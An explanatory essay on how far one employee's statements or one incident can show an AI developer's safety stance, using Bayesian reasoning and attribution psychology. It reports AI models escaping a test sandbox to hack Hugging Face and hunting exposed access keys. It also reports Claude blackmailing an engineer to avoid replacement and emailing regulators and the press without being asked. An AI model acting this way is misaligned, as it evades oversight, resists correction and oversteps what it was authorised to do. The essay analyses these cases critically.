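# Judging an AI Developer's Safety Stance from One Employee or One Incident

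## What a developer's safety stance is and what outsiders can see

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Its safety stance is what the company as a whole intends to do, has committed to do and does about the risks of those models. Legislators, customers, investors and job applicants have reasons to judge that stance, but most of them never see the work itself. They see only fragments, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, a May 2025 post about whistleblowing by Anthropic's model Claude, a leaked memo or an accident during a test. How well one fragment supports a judgement about a company depends on what is being judged, where the fragment came from and how many inferences it takes to get from the fragment to the judgement.

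### Four meanings of "safety stance"

Someone who says that a company takes safety seriously may mean that its leaders want to avoid harm, that it has committed to precautions, that it actually takes them, or that it can make its models safe. Some of these can be true of a company while others are false.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's intentions and conduct seemed to diverge. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview staff, later estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, includes both the appeal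 and the estimate. They don't prove hypocrisy, since a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down together and still decline to slow down alone. But anyone who had read the essay as a description of Anthropic's own pace would have been wrong. Amodei announced only on 30 November that the initial training of the company's latest model would be delayed by at least six weeks.

Commitments and conduct are only slightly easier to compare. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their 2023 pledges to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The pledges were often vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public, so a company may have scored low because it disclosed little as well as because it did little.

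People most often forget that a safety stance includes a developer's ability to keep its models safe. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be isolated, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI blamed its incidents on insufficient security controls and on models that had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A developer with good intentions could have had the same failures.

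A developer's conduct can also look better than its ability to make models safe. In September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision to delay the release counts in OpenAI's favour, but the reason for it suggests that OpenAI cannot yet reliably keep such a model within those limits.

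Much of what developers publish about safety is in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a written policy in which a company commits to measuring certain risks and says what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Twelve companies published one in 2025, though implementation "can be mixed", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025). A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a particular model, and it offers some evidence of conduct and ability. Many of the findings in system cards come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Because the testers are looking for the worst case, their findings are a poor guide to how the model usually acts.

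### Who is speaking

Courts have long had to decide whose words count as a company's. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, a litigant may use an out-of-court statement against a company if it came from someone the company had authorised to speak on the subject. A litigant may also use an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, if the employee still held the job when making it. Indiana University's *Things Arbitrarily Excluded from Hearsay Under Rule 801(d)* gives the example of a maintenance man who regularly empties the bins and says he has seen toxic waste thrown away improperly. His statement can be used against the firm even though he has no authority to speak for it.

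Courts limit which employee statements count against an employer. According to the legal text *Agent Admissions*, a truck driver's remarks about his own accident count, but his remarks about a securities investigation do not. The Fifth Circuit (1995), a US federal appeals court, cited an earlier case in which a bank employee's statement was inadmissible because she no longer worked at the bank when she made it. These rules determine what a jury may hear, not what is true, but it is also useful to ask whether an AI company employee's job covered the subject and whether the employee still held that job when speaking.

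An official statement is, by definition, made on the company's behalf. It is the best source for what a developer has committed to, but a weaker one for what it does day to day. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 safety documents from three makers of AI chatbots and found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear.

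Executives' statements are harder to classify because the same text can commit the company and express a personal opinion. The training delay in Amodei's November essay is Anthropic's decision, but the belief that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" is his own, however much weight it carries inside the company. He made a similar distinction in 2024, when he told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the company did not hold fixed beliefs about the dangers of AI and treated them as an empirical question.

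An employee who posts in a personal capacity speaks only for themselves, though they may be very well informed. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic's alignment work, the effort to make models act as people intend, wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Judging whether safety research is keeping up is part of that job, but a post like this is weak evidence of what the board, which the employee doesn't speak for, will do about it.

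Former employees can talk more freely than current ones, but their knowledge becomes dated, and they can't speak for changes made after they leave. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, called its approach to safety reactive, meaning that it fixes problems only once they emerge (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). He says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch (reproduced in thezvi's newsletter, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). A court might exclude his essay because he had already resigned, but a reader has less reason to, because he published it within days of leaving and on the subject he had worked on.

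Outsiders cannot check an unnamed source's job, dates or motive, so they have to rely on the reporter. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that "many employees" no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but readers still cannot tell how many employees "many" means, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies.

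A leaked document has an author, who did not write it for the public. In March 2026 The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to more than 2,000 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he described the safeguards in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The next day he apologised for the memo's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", in a statement that Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Issues Groveling Apology for Daring to Criticize Trump* quotes at length. It is hard to tell which text better reflects what he thought, because the memo was candid but hasty, and he wrote the apology more carefully but under heavy pressure, on the day the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows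 up on the job*, treats the apology as an attempt to placate the White House. Either way, the memo is evidence of Amodei's opinion of OpenAI, but very weak evidence of how OpenAI works.

### What kind of incident

Incidents also vary in how informative they are, and the least informative ones can sound the most alarming. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 Anthropic project to build a version of Claude that lied to its users. The researchers planned to give it a public goal and a hidden one, which was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training would remove the deception. The headline "Anthropic builds a lying AI" would have been accurate, but almost no evidence of a poor safety stance. When testers provoke a behaviour on purpose, they learn what a model can do under those conditions. If anything,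 the company's decision to investigate is mild evidence of care.

A fault in the test set-up is different, because the company or its contractor built the set-up. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during security testing by an outside firm, Irregular, had let its Muse model reach the internet, where the model hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and concluded that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both cases among incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026. Neither developer intended a break-in, so the cases are evidence of how competently the companies run dangerous tests, and only indirectly of what they want.

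A failure in a released product is evidence about a company's judgement, because the company had decided the product was ready. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards (Masnick, 2026). How much this reveals about Anthropic depends on how many careful companies also release models that people can jailbreak. In his leaked memo, Amodei had described jailbreaks as common.

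Even when outsiders can compare a developer's promise with its actions, the parties often dispute whether the promise still applied. In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models by AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the framework then in force did not publicly define level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that the current version did set capability thresholds for level 4. According to Obsolete, that version still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the company had originally promised. So Anthropic dropped at least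 part of the promise, through a published revision that drew little attention to the change. Whether that counts as breaking a commitment or amending one depends on how binding one judges the first text to have been.

### From a report to a verdict

Any of these items shows that a company is careless only if the report is true, what it describes is typical of the company, and it reflects a choice the organisation made. An outsider can be wrong about any of the three.

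OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach, so the event itself easily passes the first step, but its description is more contestable. Many outlets wrote that the models had gone "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the models had been directed to do. Common Dreams explains in *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that the models were trying to score well on a hacking benchmark, and that OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such requests for the test. They nonetheless left the environment in which they were supposed to solve the problems, so Khlaaf's objection only partly answers the "rogue" description.

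OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents. In one, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys. In another, models used an internal repository to pass messages between training samples that should have been isolated from each other. These disclosures make it less likely that the first incident was a pure fluke, but they don't show how often such incidents happen, because that would also require the total number of runs from which they came.

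Outsiders are worst placed to take the third step. OpenAI chose to reduce the refusals and chose the test environment, but it did not choose the break-in. It named two causes. Underestimating its models was a forecasting error, but the insufficient security controls could have been an oversight or the result of a decision to spend money and staff elsewhere. Budgets and internal warnings would help show which it was, but outsiders seldom have either. Robinson traces the failures to a policy, OpenAI's "iterative deployment", under which it releases systems and learns from what goes wrong.

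Each uncertain step between a report and a conclusion about the company makes the conclusion less certain. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a report is true, 60% sure that the behavior it describes is typical if the report is true, and 50% sure that the behavior reflects a choice if it is typical. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. The company could still be careless for reasons unrelated to the report, so 27% is the probability that this argument holds, not the probability that the company is careless.

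### How far one item should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh an item without having to settle every step. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false.

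In this invented example, a developer is either careless or careful, and a reader considers both equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The probability that a certain kind of embarrassing incident becomes public within a year is 0.9 if the developer is careless and 0.6 if it is careful. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so such an incident becoming public raises the odds of carelessness to 1.5 to 1, and the probability from 50% to 60%.

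The move is small because most careful companies would have such an incident too. The incident feels more damning than it is because of the 0.9, the probability that a careless company would have one. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.03 instead, the ratio would be 10 and the reader would end at about 91%, even though most careless companies would never have such an incident. The starting point also matters. With the original ratio of 1.5, a reader who began at 20% would move only to about 27%.

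The evidence is weaker still if the report might be false. Suppose the press covers every real incident of this kind, and a false story circulates half the time when there was no incident. The probability of seeing a story would then be 0.95 for the careless company and 0.8 for the careful one. The ratio falls to about 1.19, and the reader ends up 54% confident that the company is careless.

The answer also depends on whether "safety stance" means ability or intention. A break-in during a test may be much more likely at a company that cannot contain its models than at one that can, but only slightly more likely at a company whose leaders don't care about safety than at one whose leaders do. The break-in would then be strong evidence about the company's ability and little evidence about its leaders' intentions.

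Several pieces of evidence can add up if they are separate. If two incidents each have a ratio of 1.5 and are independent of one another given the kind of company, their ratios multiply to 2.25, which takes an undecided reader to 69%. If the second story only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at the 60% reached after the first. Two dozen unnamed sources who have followed the same internal debates fall somewhere between independence and repetition, and an outsider can't say where without knowing how much they rely on one another.

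## The case that one person or event says little about a company

Bayes' rule only helps readers who can estimate how often careful companies have the same resignations and accidents as careless ones. Sceptics about single cases argue that most people get this estimate wrong in predictable ways. Observers explain an act by the actor's character, treat one member of a group as typical, and keep the impression even after seeing statistics that should correct it. Psychologists have tested these habits since the 1960s. If outsiders judge AI companies this way, their feeling that a memo or a test result has revealed a company's character is poor evidence, because they would have that feeling whether or not it was accurate.

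### Reading character into behaviour

In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read short essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate each writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). Students who believed the writers had chosen their side rated the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. Other students learned that the writers had been assigned a side. An assigned essay shows little about its writer's opinions, so these students should have rated the two groups almost the same. But they still rated the pro-Castro writers at about 44 and the anti-Castro writers at about 23. Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap, from 42 points to 21.

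Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. People explain behaviour by the actor's character and give too little weight to the situation. This may be because observers infer a trait from the behaviour automatically and only then, with some effort, adjust for the circumstances, which would explain why distracted people make a larger error. Judgments also depend on where observers direct their attention. In experiments with videotaped confessions, viewers who focused on the suspect found the confession more convincing than viewers who focused on the detective did.

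Most people get news about AI companies in a form that makes the error more likely. They see a short post by a named person or a description of what a model did, but not the deadline, contract or test instructions that help explain it.

### One member and the whole group

In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett studied how people generalize from one member of a group to the whole group. They gave participants an unflattering account of one woman on welfare. They told half the participants that she had been on welfare for about as long as most recipients, and the other half that she had been on it for far longer than normal. Participants came away with very negative opinions of welfare recipients in general, and the statistics they saw made almost no difference.

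In a second study, participants watched an interview with a supposed prison guard, who was humane in one version and inhumane in the other. Their opinions of prison guards in general moved towards the guard they had seen, even when the researchers told them he was not typical. Some generalising from one case is reasonable when an observer knows nothing else, but the participants mistakenly generalised about as much from an atypical case as from a typical one.

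People generalise more readily from one member to a whole group when they don't belong to the group or when it seems tightly knit. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers another student making a simple choice, and asked how many of that student's classmates would choose the same. The participants generalised more when the student came from the other university. Matthew Crawford, Steven Sherman and David Hamilton (2002) invented groups, described some of them as tightly knit, and told participants how individual members had behaved. Participants attributed one member's traits to the others in the tightly knit groups. To outsiders, an AI developer looks like a tightly knit group because it has one name and one stated mission, and only a handful of its people appear in the news.

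Psychologists also use "group attribution error" for the opposite inference, from a group's decision to its members' opinions. Scott Allison and David Messick, who named the error in 1985, told participants about public policies decided by a single leader without a vote, by a vote in which more than 90% of the population took part, or by one in which about half did. Participants inferred citizens' opinions from the outcome in all three cases, even though a leader's decision shows nothing about what citizens think. Follow-up research, including work by Leila Worth, Allison and Messick (1987), found a stronger error when the group seemed hostile, monolithic or unlike the observer's own. The error tended to disappear when people judged their own group, whose decisions they attributed to constraints such as its voting rules. Olivier Corneille and colleagues (2001) found that people see threatening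 groups as both more extreme and more uniform.

These decision experiments concern inferences from a group's decision to its members' views, as when someone concludes from a model's release that the staff must have approved of it. They are not direct evidence about resignations and posts, where the inference runs from one employee to the company. The finding about threat is still relevant, because a person who sees AI companies as dangerous, or safety researchers as censors, probably overestimates how alike the people in that group are, which makes any one of them look more representative.

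### What customers infer from one employee

Welfare recipients have no common employer, so the studies closest to the question come from consumer research. *Witnessing Incivility among Employees* (Christine Porath, Deborah MacInnis and Valerie Folkes, 2010) examined how customers react when they see one employee treat another rudely. The customers became angry and drew negative conclusions about the rest of the staff, the firm and their own future dealings with it. Porath and Christine Pearson describe a similar experiment in *The Price of Incivility* (2013). Half of the participants saw a supposed bank representative publicly scold a colleague for presenting credit card information incorrectly. Of those who saw the scolding, 20% said they would use the bank in future, compared with 80% of those who did not.

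In an earlier paper, *The Positivity Effect in Perceptions of Services* (2003), Folkes and Vanessa Patrick found that customers with little experience of a firm generalised more from a good employee than from a bad one. This is compatible with the later paper, which compared a rude incident with no incident rather than with good conduct. But it makes it hard to maintain that outsiders are simply too harsh on companies. Someone impressed by one frank and thoughtful safety researcher may be giving the whole company credit for that person's frankness.

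A bank's customers have a practical reason to generalise from one employee, because they may well deal with a different one next time. Someone asking whether an AI developer would hold back a dangerous model needs to know about a few executives and a board, and one employee's manners are even weaker evidence about them than about other employees.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. The same day Sam Bowman, an Anthropic alignment researcher, summarised the test results in a thread on X. He first reported that many months of work had turned up no sign of systematic deception. He also warned users to be careful about telling the model to "be bold" or "take initiative" when it had access to real-world tools. In the next post he described what might happen if the model thought someone was doing something egregiously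 immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial. VentureBeat quotes him as saying "it will use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators", or try to lock the user out. He did not repeat those conditions in that post, and people shared it without the rest of the thread.

In the example in Anthropic's system card, Claude was an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company and could send email. Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. After the simulated user asked a loosely related question, Claude found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and copied a news outlet before the user could step in.

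According to the system card, earlier models had done such things too, but Opus 4 did them somewhat more readily. Anthropic ran an automated classifier over 414 test conversations to count surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It flagged 58 cases for Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4. These were red-teaming conversations, and Anthropic warned that the absolute scores depended on its largely arbitrary choice of provocations, so the 14% does not measure how often Opus 4 takes such actions in ordinary use.

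The blackmail story came from another test, in which Claude was an assistant at a different fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and designed the scenario so that its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied the opposite. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is accurate about the ability but leaves out that the testers had removed the alternatives. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model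 misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, lists similar headlines and notes that the results led some people to distrust Anthropic as well as the model.

Many readers of Bowman's post took it as news about Anthropic's intentions. Austen Allred, a co-founder of a coding school, asked the Anthropic team whether they had lost their minds. A co-founder of Raindrop AI, which monitors AI systems, wrote that the behaviour was illegal and that he would never let the model near his computer. VentureBeat first called the whistleblowing a "feature", then corrected its article because nobody had deliberately designed it. The fullest record of the reactions is *Claude 4 You* by thezvi, who openly sides with Anthropic. One user called for the company to be shut down, another wrote that he would have fired Bowman, and a third described the whole thing as a deliberate plot.

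Bowman first edited the post to mention the unusual prompting and the unlimited access to tools. He then deleted the original, explaining that people were taking it out of context. He added that the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". The user who wanted the company shut down replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had already freaked out and could not process new information. Participants in the study by Hamill and her colleagues had responded in much the same way to the statistics about the woman on welfare.

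The correction arguably went too far. Anthropic said that the whistleblowing had appeared only in tests with broad access to tools and special instructions. But the system card describes the prompt in the pharmaceutical example as only "moderately leading", and testers had seen similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. Bowman had written in the thread that such cases were likely to arise more often as people used the model for autonomous work. The behaviour needed tools and some encouragement, but a customer might recreate those conditions.

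The angriest critics are also few, though easy to notice. A researcher at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's competitors, praised the company for reporting the results, and so did several people who otherwise dislike it. The episode is an example of these inferences outside a laboratory, but we can't tell from it how many readers made them.

### Which step failed

The first step, inferring the event from the report, was mostly sound. The tests took place, and Anthropic itself had published them. But the version people repeated was inaccurate because it left out the test conditions.

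The second step failed because the behaviour was not typical of how people used Claude, and the tests did not set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Theo Browne, a developer and self-described Anthropic hater, got OpenAI's o4-mini to act the same way in 15 minutes, and then xAI's Grok 3 mini. He later built SnitchBench, a benchmark of such behaviour. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, concluded from it that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

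The blackmail results support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* study, researchers put 16 models from several developers through a similar scenario, this time with a goal that conflicted with the fictional company's plans. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Someone guessing whether a single blackmail transcript from this test came from Opus 4 or GPT-4.1 would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2 in favor of Opus 4, which would raise its probability from 50% to about 55%.

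Results varied much more among Anthropic's own models, from 10% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 96% for Opus 4. A measure that varies this much within one company is a poor guide to the company's character. Anthropic had an interest in finding that its competitors' models were no better, but it published the code so others could repeat the tests.

The critics who claimed that Anthropic had designed Claude to inform on people were wrong on the third step, from the behaviour to a choice by the organisation. Browne asked Allred whether he thought the behaviour was intended, and Allred said no. But Anthropic did decide to release the model knowing what the tests had found. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who defended Bowman, thought it fair to argue against that decision. A critic who did so would at least be judging a choice the company had made.

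### The critics' best reply

Allred's considered position was better than his first post. He suspected that the whistleblowing was an unintended result of training with an "over-the-top focus on safety and alignment". More generally, a developer chooses the data and rewards that shape a model, so the model's behaviour reflects those choices even when nobody wanted that behaviour. This also weakens the analogy with Jones and Harris, because the writers in their study had opinions before anyone assigned them an essay, while a developer creates much of a model's character.

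A year later, researchers at Anthropic partly confirmed this for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had left gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools a model uses when it acts on its own. The researchers argue that in an unfamiliar scenario with tools, the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its earliest training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

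Their experiments show how much the training mattered. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, misconduct fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas.

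So the critics were right that Anthropic's choices had shaped the behaviour. But Allred's diagnosis of the blackmail was close to the reverse of the truth, since Claude had received too little of the relevant safety training. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the whistleblowing, so too much moral training remains a possible cause of it. Other companies' models also blew the whistle, which makes a cause specific to Anthropic less likely.

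The system card offers critics better evidence about Anthropic's competence than the story about the drug trial. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the model's training, and early versions would help plan terrorist attacks when instructed to. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested one early version, advised against deploying it even internally. Anthropic says it largely fixed the problem before release, but thezvi found no sign that it had asked Apollo to test the final version. These facts require fewer inferences because they concern the company's own procedures.

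Later good results need the same caution. The Next Web (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Such a score may mean little, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios built to resemble the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

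Behaviour close to the original whistleblowing has also persisted. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected Claude's concerns about a failed safety test. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Bowman co-wrote, also lists the coaching of whistleblowers among recent failures of frontier models. The May 2025 result was therefore not a fluke, though these later findings also come from simulations.

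### How far the psychology carries

The psychology is less settled than the classic experiments suggest. In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of the related claim that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by their character. The average effect was close to zero, between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on the measure. The pattern appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. Companies and their critics often show the pattern for negative events after an accident, when the company blames circumstances and the critics blame the company.

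Malle thought the evidence had mixed implications for the fundamental attribution error. It did not support the claim that observers generally prefer to explain behavior by character rather than circumstances, but it did not contradict the claim that they infer a lasting disposition from a single act. The case against judging a company by one incident depends only on the second claim.

Other researchers have questioned whether the inference is an error. Seymour Epstein and Lynn Teraspulsky (1986) asked people to estimate how strongly different behaviours go together, and found that the estimates closely matched the measured correlations. Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul (2015) argued that earlier studies had used the wrong standard of rationality, because situations constrain people to different degrees. Someone who has to defend Castro can still do it half-heartedly, so a wholehearted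 essay is slight evidence that the writer supports him. On this account, the students in 1967 were right to leave some gap between the two groups of writers, though not necessarily one of 21 points.

Participants in the experiments also had much less information than a real observer can use. They judged from one essay or one interview, while a reporter who has covered OpenAI for years can compare a new incident with earlier ones and ask other people about it. And a bias in the average judgement of many students does not prove that any particular judgement about a company is mistaken.

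A deeper difficulty is that a company, unlike the population of people on welfare, chooses its members and directs their work. It also dismisses some of them, and employees who dislike its priorities tend to leave. Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that these processes make the members of an organisation increasingly alike. If he is right, one employee may reveal more about a company than one welfare recipient reveals about the others.

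How much more depends on how far employees' views differ between companies rather than within them. Let ρ be the share of the total variation that lies between companies. For a randomly chosen employee, the best linear estimate of the company's average is then:

estimated company average = industry average + ρ × (employee's score − industry average)

Suppose employees rate their confidence in their employer's safety work from 0 to 100, the industry average is 50, and one employee answers 20. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between companies. If ρ is 0.1, the estimate for the company is 47, close to the industry average. If ρ is 0.5, it is 35. Even with ρ at 0.1, ten randomly chosen employees who average 20 would lower the estimate to about 34. But an employee who posts or resigns in protest isn't randomly chosen, so the formula overstates how much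 we can learn from their score.

ρ also depends on the subject. Management sets release procedures and security rules for everyone, so an employee who accurately describes one is describing the whole company's practice. Opinions about whether AI will end in catastrophe can vary widely among people in the same office. Bowman's thread was largely of the first kind because it described tests that Anthropic had run and written up, so one employee was enough to establish what those tests had found. But the critics were drawing conclusions about Anthropic's intentions, which he had not described.

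## The case that insiders and incidents are strong evidence

People who put more trust in insiders and incidents base their case on examples like Bowman's thread, in which an employee reported what his job had let him see. They accept that observers read too much into single cases, but they point out that most of what outsiders know about an AI developer comes from the developer, which decides what to measure and publish. A reader who discards every resignation and accident as unrepresentative is left with little except the company's own account.

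### What insiders can offer

An employee may see a model months before its release, or learn which teams get computing power and which internal warnings go unanswered. Little of this appears in a system card, and some of it is never written down, such as what executives say about the dangers when no reporter is present.

Insiders have a decent record of exposing fraud in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Fraud is easier to identify than carelessness about AI, though. An accountant can point to a false entry, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal and concerns harm that has not happened yet.

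Speaking up also often hurts an insider's career. Of the named employees in the fraud study, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about AI's risks. Defenders of insiders argue that people rarely accept such losses for a claim they don't believe.

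Their last argument is that an employee may be able to warn of harm before it happens, while an accident report comes afterward. Suppose an inquiry costs $1 million and would avert a $100 million loss if the warning is true. The inquiry is worth its cost if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. This is a good reason to investigate even a doubtful warning, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

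### Five tests of testimony

Someone can hold this view without believing every employee who speaks out. Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker had access to what they describe, when they sacrificed something to speak, when they give details that others can check, when someone has independently corroborated the claim, and when the company's response doesn't refute it.

An insider's access to the facts depends on the claim as well as the job. A researcher may know exactly how much computing power one team received but nothing about what the board discussed. So a reader has to judge the insider's access separately for each claim, even when all the claims come from the same post.

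Someone who gives up money or a career to speak out probably believes what they are saying, though they can still be wrong. A critic may also gain an audience or a job with a competitor, which makes the sacrifice weaker evidence of sincerity.

Details matter because they give other people a chance to prove the speaker wrong. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril". He may have been right, but that sentence contains no detail about Anthropic that an outsider could check, such as a date or a budget.

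Corroboration counts most when it comes from people with their own view of the events. A large audience adds nothing to it.

The company's answer to a claim is evidence because the company has the records. If it could easily refute a specific claim but offers only generalities, the claim becomes more likely, but only somewhat, because companies also keep quiet on legal advice. This is especially common before they go public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to do in September 2026.

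### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 does well on most of these tests. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led a team trying to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

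Outsiders could compare Leike's remark about computing power with a public promise. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. Later in May 2024, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. He cited about half a dozen people, some of whom may have worked with Leike and so not been entirely independent of him, but people that close to the team were well placed to know what it had received.

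Kahn's report does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Only ten months of the four years had passed, and the promise did not specify how much computing power the team would get each year. But OpenAI dissolved the team that same month and moved its work into other research groups, which made it hard to believe that most of the computing power was still to come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do, and did not dispute the specific claim about computing power.

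It is less clear what Leike lost by speaking out. He gave up a senior post, but within weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor that stood to gain from his criticism. A reader who suspects his motives can discount his opinion of OpenAI's culture, but the claim about computing power no longer depends on his word alone. That claim is strong evidence that OpenAI gave one team's long-term research lower priority than other uses of its computers, and weaker evidence about the safety work of teams that Leike did not run.

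### Jacob Coxon's job and motives

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to the one Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The posts are similar in tone but differ as evidence. Leike described how one company had treated his own team, while most of Coxon's claims are about what other people believe and where the industry is heading.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon, 27, was a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The job gave him a good view of how fast models were improving, but it did not put him in charge of safety tests or release decisions.

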